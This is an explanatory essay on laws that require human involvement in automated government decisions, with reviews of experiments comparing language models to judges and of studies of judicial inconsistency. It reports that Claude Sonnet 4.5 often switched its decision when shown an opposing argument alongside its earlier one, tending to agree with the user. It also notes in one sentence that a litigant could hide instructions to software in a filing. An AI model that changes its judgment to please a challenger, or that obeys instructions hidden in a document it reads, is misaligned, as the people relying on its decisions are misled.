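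LOTI, a body that helps London's councils with technology, wrote *Humans in the lead* (2026) with the law firm Shoosmiths. The paper distinguishes two functions of human review. Review can determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it can also be a duty that the agency owes under data protection law. In either case, it should be timely, meaningful and competent. If an agency admits that software made the decision, it has to offer the person affected a human review afterwards. An agency can avoid the special safeguards for solely automated decisions by saying that a person decided, so it has a reason to exaggerate how much its reviewers do.

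Ministers can also decide by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. Under the heading *Automated individual decision-making*, the Data Protection Act 2018 now lets the Secretary of State declare, for police and other law-enforcement decisions, that there "is, or is not" such involvement in cases the regulations describe. The rules for other organisations include the same power. A minister could declare that approvals made in seconds don't count, which would give claimants a clear standard. But the same minister runs departments that want to process claims quickly, and could instead declare that a trained officer's approval always counts.

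### Limits by discretion in Germany and Finland

Some countries instead restrict automation according to the kind of decision. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, added in 2017, allows an agency to issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Deciding whether to waive a fine typically involves discretion. An agency has a margin of assessment when courts will largely defer to its evaluation, such as an examiner's grade.

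Section 35a's test, which rules out automating decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment, excludes fewer hard cases than it seems to. In Germany, a worker who quits loses unemployment benefit for a time unless he had an important reason to leave. German courts treat most vague terms, including "important reason", as having one correct meaning, which the courts decide for themselves. Whether the worker had an important reason is therefore a question of law and fact, with no discretion or margin of assessment, so software could decide it under the test. The test would also allow software to decide in Cox's example, where the designer is only 60 percent sure what "good cause" means.

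German benefit agencies work under a separate rule, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which allows a fully automated decision as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. This suits disputed facts much better. If the cook writes that his manager sent him home, the two accounts conflict, which looks like an excellent reason for an official to get involved. The agency must also consider relevant facts that a claimant reports and that the automated procedure would have missed, so it can't avoid considering the cook's story by designing a form with no space for it.

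Finland adopted stricter requirements in May 2023. An agency may decide a matter automatically only if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The program must follow rules that people wrote in advance based on the law, which in practice excludes decisions by statistical models and language models. If an agency refuses what someone asked for, that person must be able to request a correction free of charge, and a human must handle the request. The agency must also tell people that the decision was automated, and document who is responsible for the rules.

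The Finnish approach divides the cook's case sensibly. An official would decide whether he quit, and a program could then work out how long he goes without benefit and print the letter. Of these laws, Finland's comes closest to a rule about authorship, because it reserves the thinking for a person and leaves the rest to software. The drawback is that Finland's agencies can't use a language model to decide alone, even if it makes fewer mistakes than their officials. Lobel would presumably think this harms the people those officials misjudge. The agency also makes the first judgment about which matters need individual consideration, and an agency with a backlog will be tempted to find that few do.

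### Limits by stakes in Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, applies to most federal departments. It covers systems that help an official decide as well as systems that decide alone, so a department can't avoid it by having a person approve the system's output. Before using a system, the department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which produces an impact level from I to IV. Level I is for easily reversible decisions with little or no impact, and Level IV is for decisions with very high, irreversible impacts.

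At levels I and II, software may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must take part at specific points and make the final decision. Other duties also increase with the level. From level II upwards, for example, outside experts must review the system, and a person who is refused a benefit must get a meaningful explanation.

A department's answers to questions about risk determine the level. They give a percentage of the maximum risk score, and level III starts at 51 percent. Its answers about precautions, such as consulting experts and testing for bias, give a second percentage. If that reaches 80, the risk score is reduced by 15 percent. This reduction would move a benefits system that scores 55 percent for risk from level III to level II, where no human has to make the decision. Someone who thinks that a better process can compensate for a missing human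 would approve of this. Pasquale would probably object that the department is using precautions to avoid employing somebody who answers for the result.

A level also applies to the whole system, although the same refusal can harm one person much more than another. A claimant with savings may be only inconvenienced by losing benefits for a few months, and a successful appeal can fix that. The warehouse worker lost her apartment in eight months, and winning her appeal wouldn't get it back.

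The directive is an internal government policy, not a statute. The Treasury Board can discipline departments that ignore it, but a claimant can't simply ask a court to enforce it. Courts review the decision itself and have shown little interest in the software behind it. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant complained that officials had used a program called Chinook to help refuse him a work permit. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, then considered whether the refusal was reasonable.

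### Limits made by judges

Courts have had to make their own rules where legislators hadn't yet written any. Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, did so in 2019 after the education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to schools. Some teachers were sent far from home, or to a type of school they hadn't asked for, while lower-ranked teachers got better posts, and nobody could explain why.

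In April 2019 the court held that the algorithm was an administrative rule in mathematical form, so teachers and judges had to be able to learn who wrote it, how it worked and what it prioritized. At the time, the court accepted automation only for decisions that left the software no discretion. In December it dropped that limit and set out principles that also cover discretionary decisions. People must be able to know and understand the algorithm, it must not discriminate, and it must not be the only basis for a decision that significantly affects someone. A human must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it.

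Italy's 2025 AI law, which also reserves judging to magistrates, goes somewhat further. Article 14 allows agencies to use AI only to support their decisions and leaves the official in charge "solely" responsible for the outcome. That gives a claimant a named person to hold responsible, as Pasquale wants. It could also create the problem Elish describes, because the official bears all the responsibility but isn't guaranteed enough time to exercise it.

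**Australia.** A court that requires a person to have thought about a decision can hurt someone it might have protected. In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official entered some details into a program, which produced a letter from a template. The letter told Pintarich he could settle his debt by paying about A$839,000, described as including interest, by a certain date. He borrowed the money and paid. The tax office then said the letter was a mistake and he still owed a large amount of interest.

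Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. In their view, a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, followed by an outward sign of it. The letter was only the outward sign, because no official had decided to cancel the interest. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, objected that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how agencies now make decisions. He thought it mattered that any reasonable reader would have taken the letter for a decision.

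*Pintarich* is awkward for people who want decisions to have human authors. The majority treated human authorship as necessary to a decision, which allowed an agency to disown its own letter. The same reasoning could leave a claimant unable to challenge a refusal, since usually only a decision can be appealed. Australia's social security law avoids this by treating a computer's decision as the Secretary's own. This is a fiction about authorship, but it would help the cook by giving him a decision to appeal against.

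From 10 December 2026, Australian agencies and many businesses must also disclose their use of automation. If a program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or does something substantially and directly related to making it, the organisation's privacy policy must describe the kinds of decisions and information involved. The duty covers drafts that an officer approves as well as fully automated refusals. But the description can be general, few claimants will read the policy, and the refusal letter doesn't have to mention software.

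No U.S. federal law generally forbids agencies to automate decisions, so challenges often rest on the Constitution, which forbids the government to take away someone's property without due process. Courts treat many government benefits as property for this purpose. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court said courts should decide how much process is due by considering the importance of the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk. Courts weigh these against the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

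The *Mathews* test works a little like a budget calculation. Suppose that 8 percent of the refusals that officers approve in seconds are wrong, and that a careful twenty-minute review would reduce that to 5 percent. For every 1,000 refusals, the state would pay for about 333 hours of work, which at $45 an hour comes to $15,000, and prevent 30 errors at $500 each. If a wrong refusal costs the average claimant several thousand dollars, careful review seems well worth the money. If better software had already cut the errors to 1 percent and review caught half of those, preventing each error would cost $3,000, and the case for review would be much weaker. Courts don't do the calculation this precisely, but the example shows that under *Mathews* the value of human review lies mostly in preventing errors. Jerry Mashaw, a law professor, complained in the year of the decision that the test neglected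 people's dignity.

The facts of *Mathews* do help the cook. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without first getting a hearing in person, and the court held that the hearing could come afterwards, reasoning that disability decisions rest mainly on written medical evidence. It contrasted them with welfare decisions, which often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. An earlier case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), had required a hearing before welfare payments stopped. The cook's dispute with his manager also depends on who is telling the truth. In any case, federal law requires states to offer anyone refused unemployment benefits a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal.

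Lower courts have applied due process directly to software. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge in Idaho ruled that the state had violated due process by using an unreliable formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In 2017 another federal judge let teachers in Houston pursue a due process claim against their school district, which had rated them with a private company's secret algorithm. Without access to the algorithm, the teachers couldn't check whether their scores were right. Both judges objected to errors or secrecy, and neither held that a human had to make the decision.

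An older line of cases comes closer to that. *Morgan v. United States* (1936) concerned the fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for agents at a livestock market. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official who makes the decision has to consider the evidence, though assistants may collect and sift it. On its face, this would forbid a Nevada referee from approving a machine's ruling without considering the testimony. But when the same dispute returned to the court in 1941, the justices said that the Secretary should never have had to testify about how he reached his decision. The 1936 rule therefore requires an official to author the decision, but the 1941 ruling makes it very hard to prove that he didn't.

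### Rules that require a clinician

None of the general rules above requires the human to hold a professional licence. Some rules about medical decisions do, and they come closest in current law to the full proposal that a licensed professional should author the decision.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, governs health insurers, which are mostly private companies. Under the law, software may not deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether treatment is necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

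The statute requires a human whose licence fits the question, and it describes the work that person must do. The competence requirement addresses the objection that a surgeon's licence proves little outside surgery. The duty to review and consider would rule out approving a denial unread. This matters because ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied in bulk. The rule deliberately lets software approve treatment by itself, because a patient who gets what the doctor ordered has no reason to complain.

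SB 1120 doesn't specify who must write the reasons, so a physician could form a judgment and let a language model draft the letter. State regulators are mainly responsible for enforcement and can fine insurers. Arizona's version, in force since mid-2026, also requires the reviewing doctor to exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

The US government has adopted a similar rule for part of Medicare, its health insurance for older and disabled people. In January 2026 Medicare started a six-year trial called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. If the software finds that a request doesn't meet Medicare's conditions, an appropriately licensed clinician must decide whether it does. Medicare is a publicly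 funded programme, so this rule is a closer comparison for benefit agencies than SB 1120.

WISeR's weakness is that the companies employing the clinicians receive a share of the money Medicare saves by not paying for treatments. A clinician who approves more requests therefore earns her employer less. Her licence gives her a reason to resist that pressure but doesn't remove it. Medicare says it will audit the companies and adjust their pay for quality, and patients keep their usual right to appeal if Medicare refuses to pay.

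Under a much older rule, before the US Social Security system refuses a disability claim at the first stage, it must make every reasonable effort to have a qualified physician complete the medical part of the review, or a psychiatrist or psychologist if the claim involves a mental impairment. An examiner with no professional licence can handle the rest. The rule divides authorship by expertise, and under it the warehouse worker would have had a doctor responsible for reading her surgeon's letter.

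All of these rules fit cases in which a recognised profession can answer a specific question. The cook's case depends on which of two people is lying about a conversation in a hotel kitchen, and no licence certifies that its holder can tell, though a lawyer or judge may have had more practice. The medical rules are therefore good evidence that legislators can write a licensing requirement for official decisions, but weaker evidence that such a requirement would help outside medicine.

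### Eight seconds under four regimes

The claims officer quickly approved the refusal of the cook's claim, and the law would treat that approval differently in each of these places. For Germany and the UK, this assumes that the cook claimed the nearest local equivalent of unemployment benefit.

| Place | Is the refusal lawful? | What the cook can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Probably not, because the conflicting accounts needed an official's attention | Object free of charge within a month, then go to a social court |
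| United Kingdom | Probably, if the agency treats it as automated and offers the safeguards | Demand a human review, then appeal to a tribunal |
| Canada | Yes at impact levels I and II, and doubtful at III and IV | Ask for reconsideration, then appeal to a tribunal |
| Nevada | Probably, if the agency gives notice and a fair hearing afterwards | Appeal to a referee, then to a review board and the courts |

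The German agency broke the law whether or not the officer's click counts as human involvement. If it doesn't, the software made the decision alone, which section 31a didn't allow because there was a reason for an official to look at the case. If it does, she breached an official's ordinary duty to investigate the facts, including those that favour the claimant. The social court would mainly decide whether the cook was entitled to the money, so he could win without proving anything about the eight seconds. He could also claim compensation under the GDPR if the unlawful processing caused him damage.

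In the UK, the agency risks breaking the law mainly by pretending that a person made the decision. If it tells the cook that software refused him and that he can ask for a person to look again, it has probably complied. If it says that an officer decided and withholds the safeguards, it has broken data protection law, and he can complain to the regulator. A fully automated decision can therefore be lawful when the same decision with a token human is not. This is a reasonable way to require honesty, but an odd rule for anyone who thinks that officials should author decisions, since the agency could comply by removing the officer altogether.

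Canada's directive produces a similar result at the lower levels, where an officer's involvement is optional. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and the agency would say that the officer did, but the directive doesn't set a minimum time for reading a file. A tribunal would consider the evidence afresh and could reverse the refusal, but it wouldn't punish the agency for ignoring the directive.

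Nevada's agency can make a careless first decision because the cook gets a hearing later, so the referee matters far more than the claims officer. If the referee also approves a draft in eight seconds, the cook has had a hearing before someone who didn't consider his case, which *Morgan* forbids. He would need evidence of this, but he can't question the referee about her thinking. An obvious mistake in the ruling would help him, as invented sources did in Quebec.

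In Germany, the cook has the best chance of finding out what happened. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the Finnish bank Pankki S that people can learn from an organisation when and why its staff consulted their data, though usually not which employees did so. If the agency's records show that an officer opened his file only once, just before the refusal went out, he has a good argument that she didn't weigh his case. But the ruling refers to dates, so the agency might refuse to give him the exact times. Without them, he couldn't show that she spent eight seconds on the file rather than an hour.

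## Experiments comparing language models with judges

Many of these rules keep a person in the process regardless of whether she decides better than the software. Lobel wants lawmakers to compare the two, and the simplest way is to give judges and a machine the same case file. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the researcher Shivam Saran have done this twice, reusing experiments that other scholars had run on US federal judges. Both times, the main model they tested followed the law as written more closely than the judges did, but it is much less clear that it judged better.

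### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal based on a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution also had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

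The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had already given the case to 31 federal judges, in four versions. The judges read either an earlier ruling that no such proof was needed, which supported affirming (upholding) the conviction, or a ruling that the proof was essential, which supported reversing it. In two versions the defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, and in the other two he ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

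The experiment is designed to distinguish formalist judges from realist ones. A formalist decides by legal rules alone and should follow the earlier ruling whoever the defendant is. A realist also gives weight to policy, morality or sympathy, and should be more likely to free the remorseful defendant. Spamann and Klöhn later repeated the experiment with 91 law students. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version, or 100 times in all.

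The differences that Posner and Saran report between the groups imply roughly these rates of affirming:

| Defendant | Earlier ruling supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful | Affirming | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unrepentant | Affirming | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Remorseful | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unrepentant | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

When the defendant was remorseful and precedent supported affirming, GPT-4o affirmed every time, while the judges affirmed 40% of the time. Posner and Saran conclude that the judges were realists and that GPT-4o, like the students, was a formalist.

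The rest of the table supports that conclusion less well. When the earlier ruling favoured reversal, GPT-4o still affirmed about three times in four, so the abstract's description of the model as a judge "who applies precedent correctly" is an exaggeration. Appeals courts affirm most of the rulings they review, and Posner and Saran suspect that the model learned to do the same from its training text. With a remorseful defendant, the judges affirmed twice as often when the earlier ruling favoured reversal as when it favoured affirming, which fits neither theory. This may be due to chance, because the 31 judges were split among four versions, with about eight for each.

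Judges who found the earlier ruling's reasoning weak could also lawfully depart from it, because it was persuasive rather than binding. A judge might even have taken the defendant's remorse as a clue to what he had intended during the war, though none of the judges wrote that they did.

GPT-4o also did not work from the same materials as the judges. The trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words, more than the model could take in at once, so Posner and Saran had it summarise the judgment and the earlier ruling, then decide from the summaries. Running one model 100 times is closer to asking one judge the same question 100 times than to asking 100 judges, so the runs can show how GPT-4o responds to precedent but not how other models would.

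The written reasons bear on the dispute about whether a person's reasons are worth more than a machine's. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they had chosen, perhaps because they had only an hour. GPT-4o never did this, and it cited precedent in 99 percent of its explanations, compared with 61 percent for the judges. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that a coherent explanation doesn't prove that legal reasons produced the ruling. The same is true of the judges' explanations, none of which mentioned sympathy, although it seems to have affected their rulings.

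Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it mentioned the defendant's good works but dismissed them. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it affirmed every time and gave policy reasons for the rule it was already applying. Sympathy did affect its answers when they asked it to assess the verdict as a scholar, but according to the paper's description, it agreed more often with the conviction of the remorseful defendant.

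GPT-4o dates from May 2024, but most of the newer models that Posner and Saran tried also resembled the students more than the judges. Gemini 3 Pro could read every document in full and showed no sympathy effect. Its reported distance from the judges suggests that it followed the earlier ruling almost every time, so GPT-4o's reluctance to reverse was probably not a permanent feature of such models. Llama 4 Scout and, at one setting, GPT-4.1 favoured the remorseful defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the signs of remorse because its summaries had removed them. But they also report that those signs appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o read in full, so the explanation more likely lies in the models themselves or in some other effect of the longer file.

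Posner and Saran see the models' resemblance to law students as a weakness. They argue that unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be a worse one. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Few people would, but largely because of work that this experiment left out, such as running a trial or questioning a witness. Students could be better than judges at applying a precedent they are given and still make poor judges overall. Still, the students followed the earlier ruling more closely than the judges did, which counts against the view that a licence guarantees fidelity to the law.

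### A car crash and a damages cap

American judges do not ordinarily hear war-crimes appeals, so Posner and Saran used a car accident case in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). Daniel Klerman and Spamann had earlier given the same case to 61 federal judges. Beatrice Parker suffers severe injuries while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would receive all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

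The answer depends on where the judge sits. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard that favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann designed the case so that this would be the state where both friends lived. They put the accident in one state and the friends' home in the other, then swapped the two. They also varied which friend deserved more sympathy, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. Combining these two variations with the choice of court produced eight versions.

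GPT-5 read the complete file and gave the designated answer in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. The judges gave it in 32 of 61 cases, or 52 percent. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on either.

The paper also gives a figure of 61 percent for the judges, which comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each variation. The 52 percent figure counts every judge equally, while the regression in effect counts every version equally, although only 13 judges received a Wyoming version and 48 received a South Dakota one. This raises the estimate because judges gave the designated answer more often in the Wyoming versions. For example, one Wyoming version went to two judges, who both gave the designated answer, and it counts as much as a South Dakota version that went to 13.

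The judges' answers look less random once the cap is taken into account:

| Judge sits in | Designated answer | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas law, with the cap | 3 of 5 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska law, no cap | 7 of 8 |
| South Dakota | Kansas law, with the cap | 6 of 23 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska law, no cap | 16 of 25 |

When the designated answer gave Parker full compensation, 23 of 33 judges chose it. When it imposed the cap, only 9 of 28 judges chose it. Judges therefore applied the cap about three times in ten whether or not the law called for it. Posner and Saran think the judges may have been trying to do justice, since a cap leaves a badly injured person only partly compensated regardless of her character. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. But the groups are small, and Posner and Saran acknowledge that the data don't establish that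 judges are averse to caps.

The experiment can't show that firm rules restrain judges better than loose standards do, because the two states' laws differ in content as well as in form. Judges gave the designated answer in 10 of 13 Wyoming cases but only 22 of 48 South Dakota ones. Wyoming's firm rule points to the place of the accident, while South Dakota's looser standard points to the shared home. If judges find it natural to apply the law of the place where a crash happened, they will give the designated answer more often in Wyoming even if the firmness of the rule makes no difference. To separate the two effects, experimenters would need another version with a firm rule that always chose the law of the shared home.

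### Careless, or doing justice?

Posner and Saran, like the original experimenters, call every departure from the designated answer an error, but they question the label. South Dakota's standard lists several connections for a judge to weigh, including the place of the injury, and Posner and Saran don't think it permits only one answer. One judge who chose Kansas law pointed to the accident, the hospital treatment and the rental car, all in Kansas, and called the argument based on the shared home "trivial". If that was a lawful use of discretion, the gap in errors between the judges and GPT-5 is smaller than it looks.

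Wyoming's rule is clearer, and only three of the 13 judges departed from it. Two of those three said they were using a public policy exception to spare Parker the cap. The losing side could read that reasoning and challenge it on appeal.

The South Dakota opinions contain more clear-cut mistakes. Of the 26 judges there who departed from the designated answer, 14 reasoned that the friends had no shared home because Rodgers had since moved away, but the legal test is where they lived when the accident happened. The mistake let nine of these judges avoid the cap, so sympathy for Parker's injuries may have influenced them. But the other five made the same mistake and still imposed the cap, which is hard to explain by sympathy. Carelessness therefore seems to account for a good part of the result. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, and in a real case somebody might have caught the mistake.

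Both kinds of departure count as errors in the 52 percent, but only open refusal to apply an unjust rule is a reason to want human judges, and GPT-5 did not do this in 200 runs. A judge who gets the date of residence wrong adds nothing, and software could check her work. A judge who dislikes the cap but writes only about residence is the hardest to defend, because the losing side can't respond to an objection she doesn't state.

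If the standard really is open to interpretation, agreement among the runs has a drawback. The 100 runs of GPT-5 did not reveal the disagreement about the standard's meaning that emerged among the 48 judges in South Dakota. This is close to Cox's worry about software that settles a hard question once for everybody.

A model can also be consistently wrong. GPT-4.1 gave the designated answer in every South Dakota run and in no Wyoming run, apparently because it applied the law of the shared home regardless of the state's rule. Its overall score of 50 percent was almost the same as the judges', but anyone who relied on it in Wyoming would have received the wrong law every time. GPT-4o scored 90 percent, and when it wrongly avoided the cap in South Dakota, it often made the same mistake about Rodgers's move. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score. Posner and Saran think models are clearly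 moving towards error-free formalism, and for cases like this one they are probably right.

This test was fairly easy, though, because it supplied all the relevant law and had only two possible answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a harder one, the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The examiners included members of the Chamber and judges. The models averaged 72 percent for factual correctness but less than 40 percent for legal reasoning. The examiners would have disqualified one model, partly because its work lacked the basic formalities of a judgment, and they warned that a model's answer could look legitimate "until you read it carefully". Those models are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. But the exam shows that a high score for choosing between two states'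 laws doesn't guarantee a sound judgment in another legal system.

### The same question, asked again

A language model may give different answers to the same legal question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) condensed 500 US federal appeals in which a judge had dissented into five paragraphs each. They gave every case to three models 20 times in identical words, with the setting that controls randomness at zero. They counted a model as unstable on a case if even one of its 20 answers named a different winner. By that measure, Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 percent of the cases, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent.

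A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models weighed the same considerations differently from one run to the next, much as the original judges differed from one another. But each judge cast one vote under their own name. If a court used a model, the winner could depend on which run the court happened to keep, and an official who disliked the first answer could quietly run the model again.

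GPT-4o was unstable in the war-crimes case too. When Posner and Saran later repeated their 100 runs with the same settings, 24 produced a different decision, although the overall pattern stayed the same. GPT-5's perfect record in the car-accident case doesn't show that newer models have overcome the problem, because that question was easier than most questions that appeal judges disagree on.

Newer models seem more consistent on hard cases. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested models on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the judges. When given only the facts and the legal question, the larger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave their usual answer between 89 and 97 percent of the time. Some litigants' results would still depend on which run was used.

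### The better advocate

Courts hear arguments from each side as well as the facts. A judge should be open to persuasion, but the result shouldn't depend mainly on who has the better lawyer. To measure how much the quality of advocacy matters to models, Suttle and Lillis had four models write short arguments for both sides of the 15 appeals, and had 20 model set-ups decide between them. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if the quality of advocacy made no difference.

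Advocacy affected all 20 models. Averaged over every pairing, the stronger advocate won 58 to 70 percent of the time, depending on which model was judging. In the most unequal pairings, the range was 63 to more than 90 percent. The large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the harder to sway, but the stronger advocate still won about 66 to 79 percent of the most unequal contests before them. GPT-5.1 was generally the best advocate and GPT-4o the worst. If the hotel cook wrote his appeal with an old, free chatbot and the hotel used a newer one, he might lose for that reason alone.

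No human judges took part, so the experiment can't show that models are easier to sway than people. Parties pay for good lawyers because they expect them to influence judges. Persuasion can improve a decision if the better advocate finds a legal point the judge would have missed. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence of this, since an advocate did slightly better when it had seen the arguments from the real case. But when two law graduates compared the same advocates' work, neither ranked GPT-4o last. The models were apparently responding in part to something the graduates didn't value, although the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

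The effect of order is harder to excuse, because no legal principle makes it relevant which side's argument comes first. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the winner in 11 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 14 to 17 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16 to 18 percent. GPT-5-nano, a small model, changed it in 58 percent at its lowest reasoning setting. A court could run every case in both orders and send those with conflicting results to a person, but it would have to pay for the second run and admit how often the results conflicted.

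Some models also changed their decisions easily when challenged. Suttle and Lillis showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 its earlier decision and an argument for the other side, and it switched in 55 to 66 percent of trials. When they gave it the same argument without its earlier decision, it switched in only 11 to 18 percent. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in fewer than a fifth of trials either way. So a judge who argues against a draft to get a second opinion may find that some tools just agree with her.

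All the advocates were instructed to argue honestly. Real parties sometimes lie or withhold documents, and a party who knew that software would read the file might hide instructions to it in a filing. The models also didn't have to resolve disputed facts. The war-crimes file included an agreed statement of facts, another judge had already found the facts in the car accident case, and the models received the split appeals as summaries. GPT-5's perfect score on Kansas and Nebraska law is therefore no evidence either way about whether it could tell if the cook or his manager was lying.

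## Field studies of people deciding with and without algorithmic advice

The judges whose answers Posner and Saran reused knew that those answers would not send anyone to prison or cost anyone $500,000. Field studies follow officials through real caseloads, where mistakes do hurt people. But real cases have no designated answer, so researchers need an indirect way to tell good decisions from bad ones. The most convincing studies rely on a court assigning cases at random or on researchers randomly choosing which cases come with a score.

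### How much depends on the judge

From October 2020 to June 2026, one immigration judge in San Francisco refused 2.0 percent of 1,187 claims for asylum, which is protection for people who fear persecution at home. Another judge there refused 48.8 percent of 1,166 claims over the same period. These figures come from TRAC, a research project that analyses US government records.

The agency that runs the immigration courts says it assigns cases at random within each court. If so, judges who hear enough cases get a similar mix of strong and weak claims, and a gap this large must come from the judges. About 47 of every 100 applicants would then have won before one of the two judges and lost before the other. Comparing a judge in San Francisco with one in Miami wouldn't show this, because applicants in different cities come from different countries and have unequal access to lawyers. Even within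 one court, the comparison can mislead because some judges handle specialised dockets, as TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) acknowledges.

That edition covers fiscal years 2019 to 2024 and shows how much courts differ in this respect:

| Court | Judges | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 50 | 1.3% | 91.6% |
| New York | 79 | 3.2% | 92.6% |
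| El Paso | 5 | 14.7% | 81.0% |
| Tucson | 5 | 55.6% | 71.7% |
| Batavia, New York | 2 | 80.0% | 82.1% |

Luck explains a little of the difference between asylum judges' refusal rates. If fifty judges each had a 50% chance of refusing any claim, and each decided 100 cases, the strictest and most lenient judges' refusal rates would typically differ by about 22 percentage points. In San Francisco, where all fifty judges had decided at least 100 cases, the difference was 90 points. A year later it was still above 90 points, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025).

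The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found similar gaps in 2008. After it controlled for differences between cases, people who had applied on their own initiative were at least four times as likely to win before the most lenient judge as before the strictest in 14 of the 19 courts it studied. US law requires immigration judges to be lawyers, so a law licence doesn't ensure that adjudicators agree.

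The government has since replaced much of the bench. *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (TRAC, 2026) counted 279 immigration judges who lost their jobs or resigned in fiscal 2025 and 2026, about 38 percent of those in post beforehand. The San Francisco court has shut down (Rodriguez, 2026, *San Francisco immigration court shuts down after purge of judges*). In June 2026, judges nationwide refused 94 percent of asylum claims. Among 130 judges who kept their jobs and decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three in four refused a larger share at the end than at the start, by 33 percentage points on average.

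Judges can't differ much when they deny nearly every claim, so the courts may now look more consistent without being more accurate. The episode also bears on the fear that a ministry could retrain a court's software overnight. Replacing people is slower, but this government made substantial progress in under two years. It's hard to say how much of the change came from pressure on judges, because grant rates were already falling before the new administration took office, and policies and caseloads also changed.

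### Guessing what jailed defendants would have done

Bail decisions are easier to study than asylum refusals, because researchers can see whether a released defendant returns to court, while a judge who refuses asylum seldom learns whether she was right. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used past cases from New York City to train a model to predict misconduct after release, mainly missed court dates. They then compared the model's choices with the judges'.

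These studies are difficult because court files show how defendants behaved only if a judge released them. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. It is risky to assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because the judge may have jailed him for something missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo.

Random assignment helps here too. Suppose two judges are each randomly assigned 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and count the ten that the model rates riskiest as jailed. If seven of those ten missed court, only 11 of the remaining 80 did. Including the ten the lenient judge jailed, this makes 20 people jailed, the same number as under the strict judge, but three fewer people miss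 court. The researchers don't have to guess how the model's ten would have behaved, because the lenient judge released them.

The method works only for a model stricter than the most lenient judge. For defendants whom even lenient judges jail, Kleinberg and colleagues had to try a range of assumptions.

In their simulations, the model could reduce misconduct by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more misconduct. It could narrow racial disparities at the same time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, note the study's finding that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people accused of something serious as dangerous. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across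 the whole range of risk, not just the next-riskiest defendants. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, perhaps because it applied their usual habits more consistently.

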